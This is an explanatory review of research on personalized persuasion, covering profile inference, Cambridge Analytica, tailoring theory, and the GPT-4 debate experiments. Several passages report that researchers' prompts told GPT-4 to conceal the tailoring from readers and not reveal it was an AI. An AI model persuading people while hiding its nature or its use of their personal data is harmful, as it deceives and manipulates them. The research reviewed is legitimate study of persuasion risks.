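# Personalized persuasion by language models that know or infer who they are talking to

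## What is personalized persuasion, and what did language models change?

Personalized persuasion means fitting a persuasive message to the person receiving it. For example, a campaign might want two people to support action on climate change, one who cares most about loyalty and one who cares most about fairness. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, write a short political speech for each kind of reader. The speech for readers who value loyalty opened with a question about standing up for the people and places one loves, then turned to rising seas that threaten coastal communities. The speech for readers who value fairness opened with a question about a just world with clean air and water for everyone, then turned to the low-income communities and people of color whom climate change hits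 hardest. Both speeches ask for the same thing but give different reasons.

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication. An attribute is a fact about a person that a message can fit, such as age, political party, a personality trait or a moral value like loyalty. A profile is the set of attributes a persuader holds about one person, and tailoring means fitting the content or wording of a message to a profile. A generic message is one written without any information about the reader. Microtargeting, a term from campaigning and advertising, means using data about individuals or small groups to tailor political or commercial messages to them, or just to select which ready-made message each of them sees.

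### Persuasion and manipulation

Manipulation influences people by deceiving them or by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning. Researchers who study language models (programs that are trained on large amounts of text and write replies to instructions) mostly treat it as one kind of persuasion. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) divides persuasion into manipulation and rational persuasion, which relies on facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, makes the same division.

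Philosophers don't agree on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its 2026 revision, groups the competing definitions by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. The definition above draws on the first two, so it leaves out forms of pressure such as nagging and emotional blackmail, which many people would call manipulative.

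Tailoring a message to its audience can be acceptable or manipulative. Nobody would object to a doctor explaining the same risk differently to a nurse and to a teenager. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes a harder case in which a candidate who privately doubts the existence of God quotes Scripture to religious voters so that they will think he shares their faith. The voters reason well from what he tells them, but he has plausibly still manipulated them by fitting his message to their values. Gorin goes further and argues that a person can manipulate someone while offering only good reasons, a conclusion he calls surprising.

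### Where a profile comes from

Sometimes the person supplies the information. For an experiment reported in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), Americans filled in a form about their age, party, religion, occupation and six other attributes, and a web application passed some of the answers directly to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. A persuader can also buy or record the data. US campaigns use voter files and consumer databases, and shops keep sales records.

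The remaining route is inference, where a model or other system works out an attribute from text or behavior instead of relying on the person to state it for this purpose. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) describes a large American retailer that used shopping records to predict which customers were pregnant and sent them matching offers. Inferred attributes are more likely to be wrong than stated ones, and the people they describe may not know that anyone holds them.

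Chatbots add a new source of personal information. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), the marketing researcher Jacob Teeny points out that people often confide in chatbots, and that a chatbot could prompt them to reveal more.

### Finding out what a person is like

To tailor a message, a persuader must first find out what someone is like and then write something that suits them. Teeny and Sandra Matz call this the "identification-customization" challenge in *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*. Software made the first step easy well before it could help much with the second.

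The best-known demonstration is a 2013 study by Kosinski and his co-authors. They had data on 58,466 American volunteers who used a Facebook application called myPersonality, with an average of 170 Likes each (a Like is a click that marks approval of a page, photo or product). They built a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, and entered a 1 wherever a user had clicked. They then used singular-value decomposition, a standard technique, to compress the columns into 100 components that summarize which Likes tend to occur together. Finally, they fitted regression models to predict each attribute from the components, and tested the predictions on users left out of the fitting.

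The models scored 85% at distinguishing Democrats from Republicans, 95% at distinguishing African Americans from white Americans, and 88% at distinguishing gay from straight men. The score is the chance that a model, given one randomly chosen person from each group, correctly identifies which is which, so random guessing would score 50%. Labeling individuals is harder, especially when one group is small. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample were classified as gay, so anyone who used the model to identify gay men would wrongly pick many straight ones. The clues were often obscure. For example, liking "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence.

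Predictions of personality were less accurate. The correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.43 for openness to experience, 0.40 for extraversion, and no more than 0.30 for the other traits of the Big Five, the standard five-trait model of personality. A correlation of 0.43 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation between people. The questionnaire was also imprecise, since openness scores correlated only 0.50 when the same people took it twice. Later work found similar results. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites one meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.40 across the five traits, and another with an average of about 0.3. Predictions this accurate are useful across a million people, even though they are often wrong about individuals.

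Kosinski and colleagues suggested that an online insurer's advertisements might stress security to anxious customers and potential threats to calm ones. Psychologists later tested Facebook advertisements matched to users' personalities.

### Cambridge Analytica

The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica made personalized persuasion notorious. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at the University of Cambridge, built a Facebook app with a personality quiz, which about 300,000 people used. Facebook then let apps read data about users' friends, so the app collected data on up to 87 million people, by Facebook's estimate. Kogan modeled their personalities, and his company shared data on about 30 million registered American voters with Cambridge Analytica's parent group. Cambridge Analytica matched these voters by name, date of birth and location to the voter files and consumer data it already held,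 scored them on partisanship and other criteria, and looked for clusters of similar people that campaigns could advertise to.

This account comes from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, which investigated for three years. Its final letter to Parliament (2020) suggests the technology was less impressive than the firm claimed. The firm had advertised "over 5,000 data points" on each of 230 million American adults, which the regulator thought may have been an exaggeration. The firm used mostly off-the-shelf software. Its predictions were reasonably accurate for people whose data had trained the models, but accuracy was "likely much lower" for anyone new. In internal messages, staff doubted the firm's public claims. The investigators could not establish whether Kogan's data was used in any specific part of a campaign.

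Cobbe (2020), in *Behind Cambridge Analytica lay a bigger threat to our democracy*, concluded that the inquiry had found no smoking gun and that the firm had distracted people from the power of platforms such as Facebook. That seems fair, but the regulator was examining how the firm handled data and did not measure whether the advertisements influenced voters. Its findings cast doubt on the company's boasts without showing that the advertisements failed.

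A more general reason for doubt was that microtargeting needs effect heterogeneity, meaning that different people respond differently to the same message. If everyone responds most strongly to the same message, a campaign can send it to everybody and gain nothing from a profile. Hackenburg and Margetts cite a body of research in which such differences are rare, along with a more recent and more extensive evaluation that found an advantage for microtargeting on some issues.

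### Writing to suit

Before language models, even a persuader with perfect profiles lacked enough writers to make full use of them. Suppose a campaign splits each of the Big Five traits into high and low, which makes 32 kinds of reader. Adding two parties and three age groups makes 192, each of whom needs a separate text on every issue. No campaign staff would write them all, so it was only practical to write for a handful of segments. People are also not especially good at tailoring arguments to other people. Matz and colleagues note that human authors tend to produce the arguments that would persuade themselves.

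Language models removed most of that labor. The prompts (written instructions to the model) behind the climate speeches were one sentence long and named the moral value the text should appeal to. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Rogiers, Noels and colleagues, 2024) describes the change as a move from selecting among messages that people had written to generating tailored ones automatically. Hackenburg and Margetts did this with a simple application that listed a participant's attributes, asked GPT-4 for an argument of around 200 words that would persuade such a person, and displayed the result during the survey.

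Their standing instructions also told the model not to let the reader notice the tailoring and not to reveal that it was an AI. The researchers wanted to imitate real campaigns and get the largest effect they could. Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence, and by that definition these two rules might be enough to make the messages manipulative, even if their arguments were sound.

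### How researchers measure a change of mind

Cheap tailoring matters only if it works. To test a persuasive message, researchers usually assign people at random either to read it or to join a control group that does not. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so if their opinions later differ by more than chance would produce, the message caused the difference.

In the DeepMind study, 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India first rated their belief about a question of policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the question with a language model for at least five exchanges, while a control group turned over information cards. Everyone rated their belief again. Finally, they had two chances to act on their view, one by committing to something in principle and one with money. Comparing the change in ratings between the two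 groups shows how much of the movement came from the conversation rather than what would have happened without it.

The measured effect of a persuasive message depends on what the control group sees. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group cards that favored one side, so they measured what a conversation adds over one-sided text. Hackenburg and Margetts gave their control group nothing to read and asked for opinions only once, at the end. With 8,587 participants, random assignment was enough to make the groups comparable. The same message would probably appear more persuasive in the second design.

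Researchers commonly report the result as a percentage-point effect, which is the difference in average agreement, on a 0 to 100 scale, between people who got the message and people who did not. When GPT-4 argued against stronger digital privacy rights, agreement rose by 6 to 8 percentage points, depending on the version of the message. Hackenburg and Margetts also describe this gain as a relative increase of nearly 50%. The relative figure is much larger because few people held that position to begin with.

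Some studies ask people how persuasive a message seems instead of measuring whether it changes their minds. In their first study, Matz and colleagues showed participants pairs of iPhone advertisements, one written for extraverts and one for introverts, and had them mark on an 11-point scale which they found more effective. This shows which advertisement a person prefers, but not whether either one made anybody want the phone. The team used other measures in some of their later studies.

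How people rate a message or its source can differ from how much it changes their opinions or behavior. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change how much they gave. Even if, for each of two messages, the people who rate it higher also tend to change their opinions more, the message with the higher average rating can still change opinions less. One of the main defenses Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave of their findings in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* was that they had measured attitudes directly.

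### Two comparisons that readers confuse

An experiment can compare a model that has a profile with a human persuader, or it can compare the model with itself, once with the profile and once without. Only the second comparison isolates tailoring. Write T for the effect of the tailored model, U for the same model untailored, and H for a human who has no profile. Then

T − H = (T − U) + (U − H)

The first bracket on the right is the effect of tailoring. The second is the model's general advantage over people, which may come from fluency, speed or having many facts at hand. If a model beats humans by five points with or without a profile, T − H is five, but tailoring has contributed nothing.

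This confusion appears in research papers as well as headlines. In the best-known debate experiment, GPT-4 with its opponent's profile had 81.2% higher odds of persuading than a human without one, which is a T − H figure. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) report this correctly in the introduction to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, but they treat the 81.2% as the gain from personalization when they choose their sample size. Their own experiment can't measure that gain, because they aimed to compare training methods and tailored the texts in every condition that used a model. Pooled results don't help much either, because *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that had explicitly used personalization.

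Hackenburg and Margetts designed their experiment to measure T − U. One group read a message that GPT-4 had tailored to their attributes, and another read a generic message from the same model on the same issue. They also included a false targeting condition, in which the model tailored its message to attributes the reader did not have. Asking a model to tailor a message may change its writing in ways unrelated to the reader, for instance by making it warmer or vaguer. If falsely targeted messages persuade as well as correctly targeted ones, the accuracy of the profile cannot explain the effect of tailoring.

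## How could knowing someone make an argument more persuasive?

A persuader who knows something about a reader can adapt the message to them. Hackenburg and Margetts, for example, told GPT-4 to use the reader's attributes to choose its "arguments, tone, and style". Each of these affects readers in a different way, but adapting them helps only if people differ in what persuades them.

### What a persuader can adjust

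The most obvious use of a profile is to choose which arguments to make. A 200-word message has room for perhaps three or four. Someone defending a carbon tax could talk about heating bills, jobs, air quality or the climate in 2080, and should pick the topics the reader cares about. Campaigns did this long before language models. *Persuasive Political Targeting* (Druckman, 2023) describes how Ronald Reagan's team used private polls in 1980 to find positions he shared with different groups, such as economic policies with high earners and social policies with born-again Christians. Space matters less in a long conversation, where a chatbot can make more points. Making more points could also raise the information density (the number of checkable factual claims), which is a separate reason a conversation might persuade.

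A persuader can also keep the same arguments but change the examples and vocabulary. A chatbot might explain the case for a flood barrier to a nurse in terms of triage and to a goalkeeper in terms of positioning. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, call this contextualization, a term from Hawkins and colleagues' older classification of tailoring. Contextualization is supposed to make a message feel familiar and relevant, so that the reader absorbs it.

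Hawkins and colleagues also list ways to signal that a message is meant for its reader, such as using the reader's name or picture, or saying that the text was customized. These signals can attract attention without changing the argument. Hackenburg and Margetts did not test them, because they instructed GPT-4 to hide the tailoring.

Finally, a message can appeal to a person's motives or values. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, cite work from 1994 in which advertisements stressing benefits to oneself did better with people who hold individualistic values, and advertisements stressing benefits to others did better with people who hold collectivistic ones. Moral reframing applies the same idea to politics by arguing for a position in terms of the audience's moral values.

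In an experiment that Druckman reviews, Bayes and colleagues (2020) induced one of three motives in Republican participants: to be accurate, to affirm their party identity, or to act on their values. The participants then read about the scientific consensus on climate change, how many Republicans believe in climate change, or the threat it poses to the purity of nature. Belief in climate change was higher when the message fitted the motive. However, the researchers had created the motives a few minutes earlier, whereas a real persuader would have to find out which motive a person already had.

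Druckman also counts matches between the reader and the speaker, which can have large effects. When two Danish parties suddenly reversed their positions on welfare issues, their supporters' opinions moved by roughly 15 percentage points. A chatbot that only adjusts its wording doesn't have the kind of relationship with readers that those parties had with their supporters.

### Careful and superficial reading

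Psychologists often explain these effects with the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion that Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. Elaboration means thinking about what a message says. When people are willing and able to do this, they take what the theory calls the central route, weighing the arguments, and any change of mind tends to last. Otherwise they take the peripheral route, relying on cues such as whether the speaker seems likable or expert, and any change of mind tends to fade.

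The theory predicts different effects for each kind of tailoring. Better-chosen considerations should help mainly with careful readers, since someone who skims a message hardly notices which arguments it contains. Familiar examples could work by either route. They can make a topic feel relevant, which encourages people to think about it, but Yazan and colleagues point out that people may also treat familiarity as a sign that the source is trustworthy. Appeals to motives could also work by either route, because a careful reader gives more weight to reasons that serve their goals, while a superficial reader may just notice that the speaker seems to be on their side.

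Signals of personal relevance are riskier for the persuader. If seeing their own name makes a reader pay closer attention, a strong argument should become more convincing and a weak one less so. A persuader with a weak argument might therefore do better without such signals.

The theory can explain almost any result after the fact, because the same feature of a message can serve as a cue, as an argument or as a reason to pay attention. The theory is more useful when researchers fix their predictions in advance. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) tested both customization and elaboration through conversation, and neither clearly beat a single generic message.

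### Attributes that people care about

Studies of tailoring differ in so many ways that it is hard to compare their results. In *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz (2026) propose a framework for classifying them by four design choices:

- **Source of the information:** Researchers can ask people about themselves, use their digital traces, or combine the two.
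- **Type of information:** It can be demographic, behavioral (such as which advertisements someone clicks on) or psychological (such as values and personality traits).
- **Complexity:** A message can fit one trait or several at once.
- **Delivery:** The message can be text, audio or video, and it can be a single message, a repeated one or a conversation.

Hackenburg and Margetts fitted a single written message to between one and nine self-reported attributes, most of them demographic. A null result from that design is weak evidence about the effect of, say, a long conversation fitted to someone's values.

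According to Yazan and colleagues, Teeny and Matz argue that tailoring to a person's demographics or opinions should not help if those attributes matter little to how the person sees themselves. For example, a 45-year-old may never think of herself as a 45-year-old, so an argument for people in their forties gives her no extra reason to agree. Teeny and Matz recommend using richer characteristics, such as personality traits and moral values.

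Even an accurate description of someone's tastes can be too coarse. In Kellogg Insight, Teeny gives the example of an advertiser who shows a fantasy film to a science-fiction fan because the genres seem close, but the fan can't stand dragons and elves. *Strengthening personalized matching by targeting persuasive messages to strong traits* (Briñol, Burton and colleagues, 2025) describes new studies in which matching had stronger effects when it took into account how certain people were of their own traits. By that reasoning, a persuader should prefer a trait that someone is sure they have to one that only shows up in a questionnaire.

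This is a plausible explanation for the weak results with demographic profiles, but not for all of them. Many Americans care a lot about their political party, which was one of the attributes GPT-4 used in the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts. Tailoring to party worked no better than tailoring to any of the other attributes.

### How much tailoring can gain

Even a persuader with perfect knowledge of everybody can gain only so much from tailoring. The limit is the difference between giving each person the message that works best on them and giving everyone the message that works best on average:

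Gain = (average, over people, of the effect of the best message for each) − (average effect of the single best message for all)

Suppose a population has two equal-sized groups and a campaign has two messages. The numbers are the percentage points each message adds to support.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Message B | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Best message for each group | 8 | 6 | 7 |

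If the campaign can send only one message, it should send A and gain 6 points. With perfect tailoring, it sends A to group 1 and B to group 2 and gains 7 points, so the profile adds 1 point.

If message B moved group 2 by only 3 points instead of 6, message A would be best for both groups and tailoring would gain nothing, even though A moves one group twice as far as the other. Effect heterogeneity is therefore necessary for tailoring to help but not sufficient, because people must also differ in which message works best on them.

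A better generic message can also make a profile less valuable. Suppose the original example also included a message C that moves both groups by 7 points. The best generic message would then gain 7 points and perfect tailoring (A for group 1 and C for group 2) would gain 7.5, so the profile would add half a point instead of one. Language models may write so well for a general audience that tailoring can add little.

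All of this assumes that the persuader knows who is in which group and what works on each group. With only A and B to choose from, a campaign that misclassified more than 40% of each group would do worse than one that sent A to everyone.

### Choosing among existing messages

Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) estimated how much more persuasive real political messages are when targeted, in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. They tested a set of existing messages, then trained a statistical model to predict which one would work best on whom. They didn't use a language model to write any of the messages.

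MIT's own account, the MIT News article *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, describes two phases. In the first, more than 23,000 people either saw one of many messages about a policy or got only basic information about it. The policy was either a universal basic income or the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill. The researchers used the results to train their model. In the second phase, they randomly assigned more than 5,000 other people to a control group, a message picked at random, the message that had performed best overall, or the message that the model predicted would suit them. The model based its predictions on one to four personal characteristics.

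Across the two policies, the targeted messages had roughly 70% more effect than the best single message. Druckman reports that they also had about three times the effect of a message picked at random. That would make the best single message about three-quarters more persuasive than a random one. So a campaign could get a large part of the benefit by testing its messages and sending everyone the best one, without knowing anything about individual voters.

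*How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed an archive of 146 experiments in which American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. The alternative to testing is to trust one's own taste, which the psychologist Tom Stafford warns against in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*. He argues that people are bad at setting aside their own reaction to an advertisement when they judge how it will affect people unlike them.

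On immigration, the targeted messages were more than twice as persuasive as the best single message, according to a summary of the paper by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, so the advantage of targeting must have been smaller on basic income. Targeting by more than one characteristic brought no further benefit. In principle, finer groups can only increase the possible gain, but they leave fewer people in each group from whom to learn what works. That may be why the extra characteristics did not help, or they may have had little to do with which message worked best.

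The advantage disappeared in a second experiment, which used professionally made videos on several issues and let the model choose different issues for different people. Targeting did no better than showing everyone the single best video, though it still clearly beat showing people untested ones. Tappin and colleagues concluded that the value of targeting probably depends heavily on the context.

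The 70% advantage is relative, so if the best single message moved support by 3 percentage points, targeting would add about 2 more. David Rand, a co-author, told MIT News that targeting is often a good idea but is "clearly not mind control". He added that a platform selling products can learn from each purchase, while a political campaign rarely finds out whether it changed anyone's mind.

A language model that tailors a message to a profile usually has even less evidence about what will persuade the reader. Tappin's model had learned from thousands of people's responses to the same messages, whereas GPT-4 had only a list of attributes, and nobody had tested the message it wrote. So the results of Tappin and colleagues suggest that tailoring can make messages more persuasive on some issues, but not that a language model will achieve that gain.

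### Do people respond differently enough?

Other research gives less reason to expect a gain. Coppock and colleagues (2018) checked whether the effects in 27 survey experiments on persuasion depended on age, education, gender, ideology, party or race, and found that none of these made a difference. In a later book, *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock argues that the same persuasive information generally moves people from different groups in the same direction and by about the same amount.

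Druckman doesn't think this rules out successful tailoring. The messages in those experiments weren't written for a particular kind of reader, so it isn't surprising that they worked about equally well on everyone. The researchers also looked mostly at basic demographics and politics, and people's responses might differ more by their motives or by which issues matter to them.

These are fair objections, but they only show that larger differences might exist. Tailoring still requires attributes that predict which message a person will respond to, and the most easily available ones don't seem to do that very well. Tappin and colleagues' first experiment is the best counterexample, since it found a gain from tailoring to ordinary characteristics. The two findings are compatible if most messages work similarly on everyone and a few work unusually well on some people.

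### How tailoring can backfire

Tailoring can also make a message less persuasive. *A Review and Conceptual Framework for Understanding Personalized Matching Effects in Persuasion* (Teeny, Siev and colleagues, 2021) notes that most research has concluded that tailoring helps, but it also discusses cases in which tailoring had no effect or backfired.

Personalized arguments can rely on stereotypes. A model told only that its reader is a 70-year-old Baptist farmer may write about harvests and Scripture to someone who would rather hear about the cost. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that training language models on human ratings may make this worse by pushing them toward the most common opinion in a group, so that very different Democrats all get the same message. They cite a 2023 evaluation of nine language models, none of which accurately reproduced the range of opinion within 22 American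 demographic groups. They did not test this possible explanation for their results, and newer models may do better.

A wrong profile can do more damage. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues distinguish a message that ignores a person's motives from one that conflicts with them, which they call an active mismatch and expect to provoke resistance. In one of their experiments, 1,101 Americans, spread evenly from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, saw an advertisement for a fictional charity that worked to reduce crime. One version stressed liberal goals, such as educating people with criminal records, another conservative goals, such as neighborhood watch groups, and a third was politically neutral.

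Mismatched advertisements lowered ratings more than matched ones raised them. The regression results imply that the most conservative participants rated the charity about 0.35 standard deviations higher after the conservative advertisement than after the neutral one (a standard deviation measures how much ratings vary between people). The most liberal participants rated it about 1.3 standard deviations lower. The liberal advertisement had smaller effects, with a gain of about 0.2 among the strongest liberals and a loss of about 0.8 among the strongest conservatives. Political moderates preferred the neutral version to the other two. So a charity that wasn't sure of its audience's politics would have done best with the neutral advertisement.

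These advertisements described their goals in openly political terms, which probably made the mismatches more irritating than a subtle change of emphasis would have. Still, the experiment shows that if researchers compare a tailored message only with one tailored to the wrong person, it may look effective just because the mismatched message did so badly. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues point out that many studies of matching have this problem.

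In traditional campaigns, a well-aimed message can also reach the wrong people. Druckman cites a study by Hersh and Schaffner in which appeals to groups such as Latinos or born-again Christians did little to persuade members of those groups but clearly put off outsiders. A private conversation with a chatbot mostly avoids this problem because nobody else sees it. The remaining risk is that the chatbot's profile of the person is wrong.

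Finally, people may dislike feeling watched. Teeny warns that too much personalization can backfire if it seems invasive or creepy. Hackenburg and Margetts cite evidence that people rate a message lower once they realize it targets them. Obvious signs that a message is personal are also the most likely to make readers wonder where the information came from.

Openly referring to someone's background can make an argument less persuasive, even when they supplied the information themselves. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people about their work or studies and their hobbies, then had them discuss a fictional city's flood defenses with an AI assistant. A neutral assistant was less persuasive when it announced that it would explain things in terms of the person's background. The references may have distracted participants from the argument. Surprise at being watched probably wasn't the reason, since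 participants had provided the information earlier in the same study.

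## Does a model win more debates when it knows its opponent's profile?

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether a profile makes a language model more persuasive. People debated either GPT-4 or another person online. GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than human debaters only when it had its opponent's profile.

### How the debates worked

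Nine hundred Americans took part in 600 debates between December 2023 and April 2024. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to join research studies, and each received about $3. Participants first reported their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers then randomly paired each person with GPT-4 or another participant and randomly assigned the topic and sides, so someone who opposed school uniforms might have to defend them.

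Before learning their side, participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5. They had four minutes to write an opening argument, three minutes to rebut their opponent's and three more to conclude. Then they rated their agreement again. "Winning" here means moving the opponent's rating toward one's own side, since there was no judge.

In half of the debates, one side could see the other's six attributes. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, includes the prompts. They listed the opponent's attributes and marked political orientation as important. They instructed GPT-4 to "astutely use this information" to persuade its opponent, but never to mention the attributes or reveal that it knew them. With or without a profile, GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each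 stage. Its human opponents had no such limit and wrote more.

The 30 topics ranged from abortion to whether the US should keep the penny. The researchers began with 60 and asked a separate group of Americans to rate them. They dropped the 10 that divided people least, then the 20 that seemed hardest to debate, and sorted the rest into three groups of ten by how strong people's opinions were. With these three groups, there were 12 combinations of opponent, profile and opinion strength, with 50 debates in each.

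### What the researchers found

The table compares each kind of opponent with a human opponent who did not have the participant's profile. It shows the change in the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent's side, adjusted for the participant's starting view.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with profile | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
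| GPT-4 without profile | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with profile | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Only the first result is statistically significant. The other two intervals include zero, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4 without a profile, or a human with one, did better or worse than an ordinary human debater.

The average shift was modest. In a simpler analysis, the difference in shift between people who debated GPT-4 with a profile and those who debated a human without one was 0.36 points on the five-point scale. In the 2024 version, people who debated another human moved 0.22 points away from their opponent on average, while those who debated GPT-4 with a profile moved 0.14 points toward it. More than half of the gap therefore comes from people hardening their views against human opponents. Salvi and colleagues suspect this happened partly because participants had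 to write their own arguments before reading their opponent's, and so persuaded themselves. Nobody in the study rated a topic twice without debating it, so the study didn't measure how far GPT-4 moved people compared with no debate.

### What 81.2% and 64.4% mean

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 30% of people who debate a human end up agreeing with their opponent's side. The odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 1.812 gives 0.78, which means that 44% of people would end up agreeing with GPT-4 when it has a profile. That is a relative increase of about 46%, so it would be wrong to call GPT-4 "81% more persuasive".

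Salvi and colleagues also express the result as 64.4%, which follows directly from the odds ratio:

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 1.812 / 2.812 = 0.644

This share counts only pairs of people whose debates ended differently. Suppose we pick one person who debated GPT-4 when it had their profile and one who debated a human. With the numbers above, there is a 31% chance that only the first ends up agreeing with their opponent (0.44 × 0.70) and a 17% chance that only the second does (0.56 × 0.30). In just over half of such pairs, both people agree with their opponents or neither does. If we ignore those ties, GPT-4 comes out ahead in 31 of every 48 pairs, or about 64%. If we count them, it comes out ahead in only 31% of pairs.

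The formula is exact for a yes-or-no outcome but approximate for a five-point scale. If all five answers were equally common after debates with humans, for example, the correct share would be about 62%.

News reports often omit these qualifications. PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality* wrongly describes 64.4% as a share of the debates in which GPT-4 and a human were not equally persuasive. GPT-4 and a human never tried to persuade the same participant, so the figure comes from comparing different people's responses to different opponents.

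### How much of the effect came from the profile?

Because the 81.2% is a comparison with human debaters, it doesn't isolate tailoring. For GPT-4 with a profile against GPT-4 without one, Salvi and colleagues report a P value of 0.04, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the profile did nothing. Dividing the two odds ratios gives the size of the effect:

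1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49

The profile therefore raised the odds by about 49%. In the earlier example, 34% of people would end up agreeing with GPT-4 when it had no profile and 44% when it had one. On a logarithmic scale, where effects on odds can be added together, tailoring accounts for about two-thirds of GPT-4's advantage over human debaters.

That estimate is very uncertain. A P value of 0.04 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.02 to 2.2, so the true effect could range from almost nothing to a doubling of the odds. Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4. The 2024 version of the study, which had 820 participants, relies on essentially the same debates with GPT-4, because the 80 people who joined later all debated other humans. It reported the same P value, but that doesn't count as a second test.

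The prompts also differed in their instructions. Without a profile, the prompt told GPT-4 to argue for or against the proposition and to be concise, but didn't mention changing anyone's mind. The extra text that supplied the profile also told GPT-4 to write arguments more likely to persuade its opponent. Some of the apparent benefit of tailoring could therefore come from giving the model a clearer goal. Giving GPT-4 somebody else's attributes (false targeting) would have separated the two explanations, but the experiment didn't include this condition.

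### Why might the profile have helped?

Salvi and colleagues used software to look for differences in how GPT-4 wrote, measuring features such as pronouns, emotional words, analytical language and ease of reading. GPT-4 wrote more analytically than people did, while people told more stories and appealed more to similarity and trust. But GPT-4's style was about the same whether or not it had its opponent's profile.

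Salvi and colleagues suspect that the profile changed which issues GPT-4 raised. In a debate about a universal basic income, it might talk about work incentives to one person and child poverty to another, in equally dry prose. This would fit the format, since one or two sentences leave room for only one point, but they call the process "a very open question". They have published the debates, so other researchers could check whether the choice of issues varied with the profile.

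The humans who had a profile may have failed to benefit from it because they had to read it, think about what it implied and write an argument in the same few minutes as everyone else. They were also ordinary participants with no particular training in debate. The experiment therefore shows little about how well a campaign professional with an afternoon to prepare could use the same information.

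Another possible problem is that sides were assigned at random, and people may argue badly for things they don't believe. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only human opponents whose side matched their prior opinion. GPT-4 with a profile still did better than they did, with odds 122.8% higher, though the interval was very wide (6.2% to 367.3%). Insincerity could explain GPT-4's advantage over people, but not why it did better with a profile than without one, because it argued for randomly chosen sides in both conditions.

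Participants may also have responded differently because they suspected they were debating a machine. They recognized GPT-4 about three-quarters of the time, and people who thought their opponent was an AI shifted more toward its side. Adjusting for this belief lowered the 81.2% figure only to 70.2%, so the belief explains little of the result.

### Topics on which people had strong opinions

On the ten topics with the strongest opinions, GPT-4's advantage over humans when it had a profile was no longer statistically significant (+64.2%, with an interval from −14.7% to +216.1%). The estimate is not much lower than the overall one, and the interval is wide because each topic group contains only a third of the debates, so the data don't support the conclusion that tailoring fails when people care about an issue. In the analysis the researchers had originally planned, which left out humans with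 profiles, the effect was significant in all three groups.

The groups themselves are also questionable. The researchers sorted topics by how far people's ratings fell from neutral, using just 20 raters per topic in the 2024 version. This put abortion and the death penalty among the topics with weak opinions, and school uniforms among those with strong ones. The researchers found that the grouping correlated very poorly with how strongly the debate participants felt. A better test would compare people with strong and weak opinions on the same topic.

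### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

Later studies have used parts of the design, but those closest to it don't repeat the full comparison of human and model debaters, each with and without their opponent's profile.

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the effect of the profile. The researchers assigned each of 266 Americans one of 50 controversial topics. One group debated GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, for at least ten minutes. A second group debated a version of GPT-4o that had a much richer profile of each person than the one Salvi and colleagues used. It included the person's demographics, a one-sentence self-description, their openness to changing their mind and their written opinion on the topic. A third group read a fixed statement and could search the web. The model or statement always opposed the participant's initial view.

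Debating the ordinary chatbot changed opinions by 0.12 points more on a five-point scale than reading the statement did, and debating the personalized one changed them by 0.18 points more. Neither figure was statistically significant. The difference between the two chatbots is 0.06 points, about a third of the standard error of either estimate, so it is no evidence for Jiang and colleagues' description of personalization as amplifying the shift.

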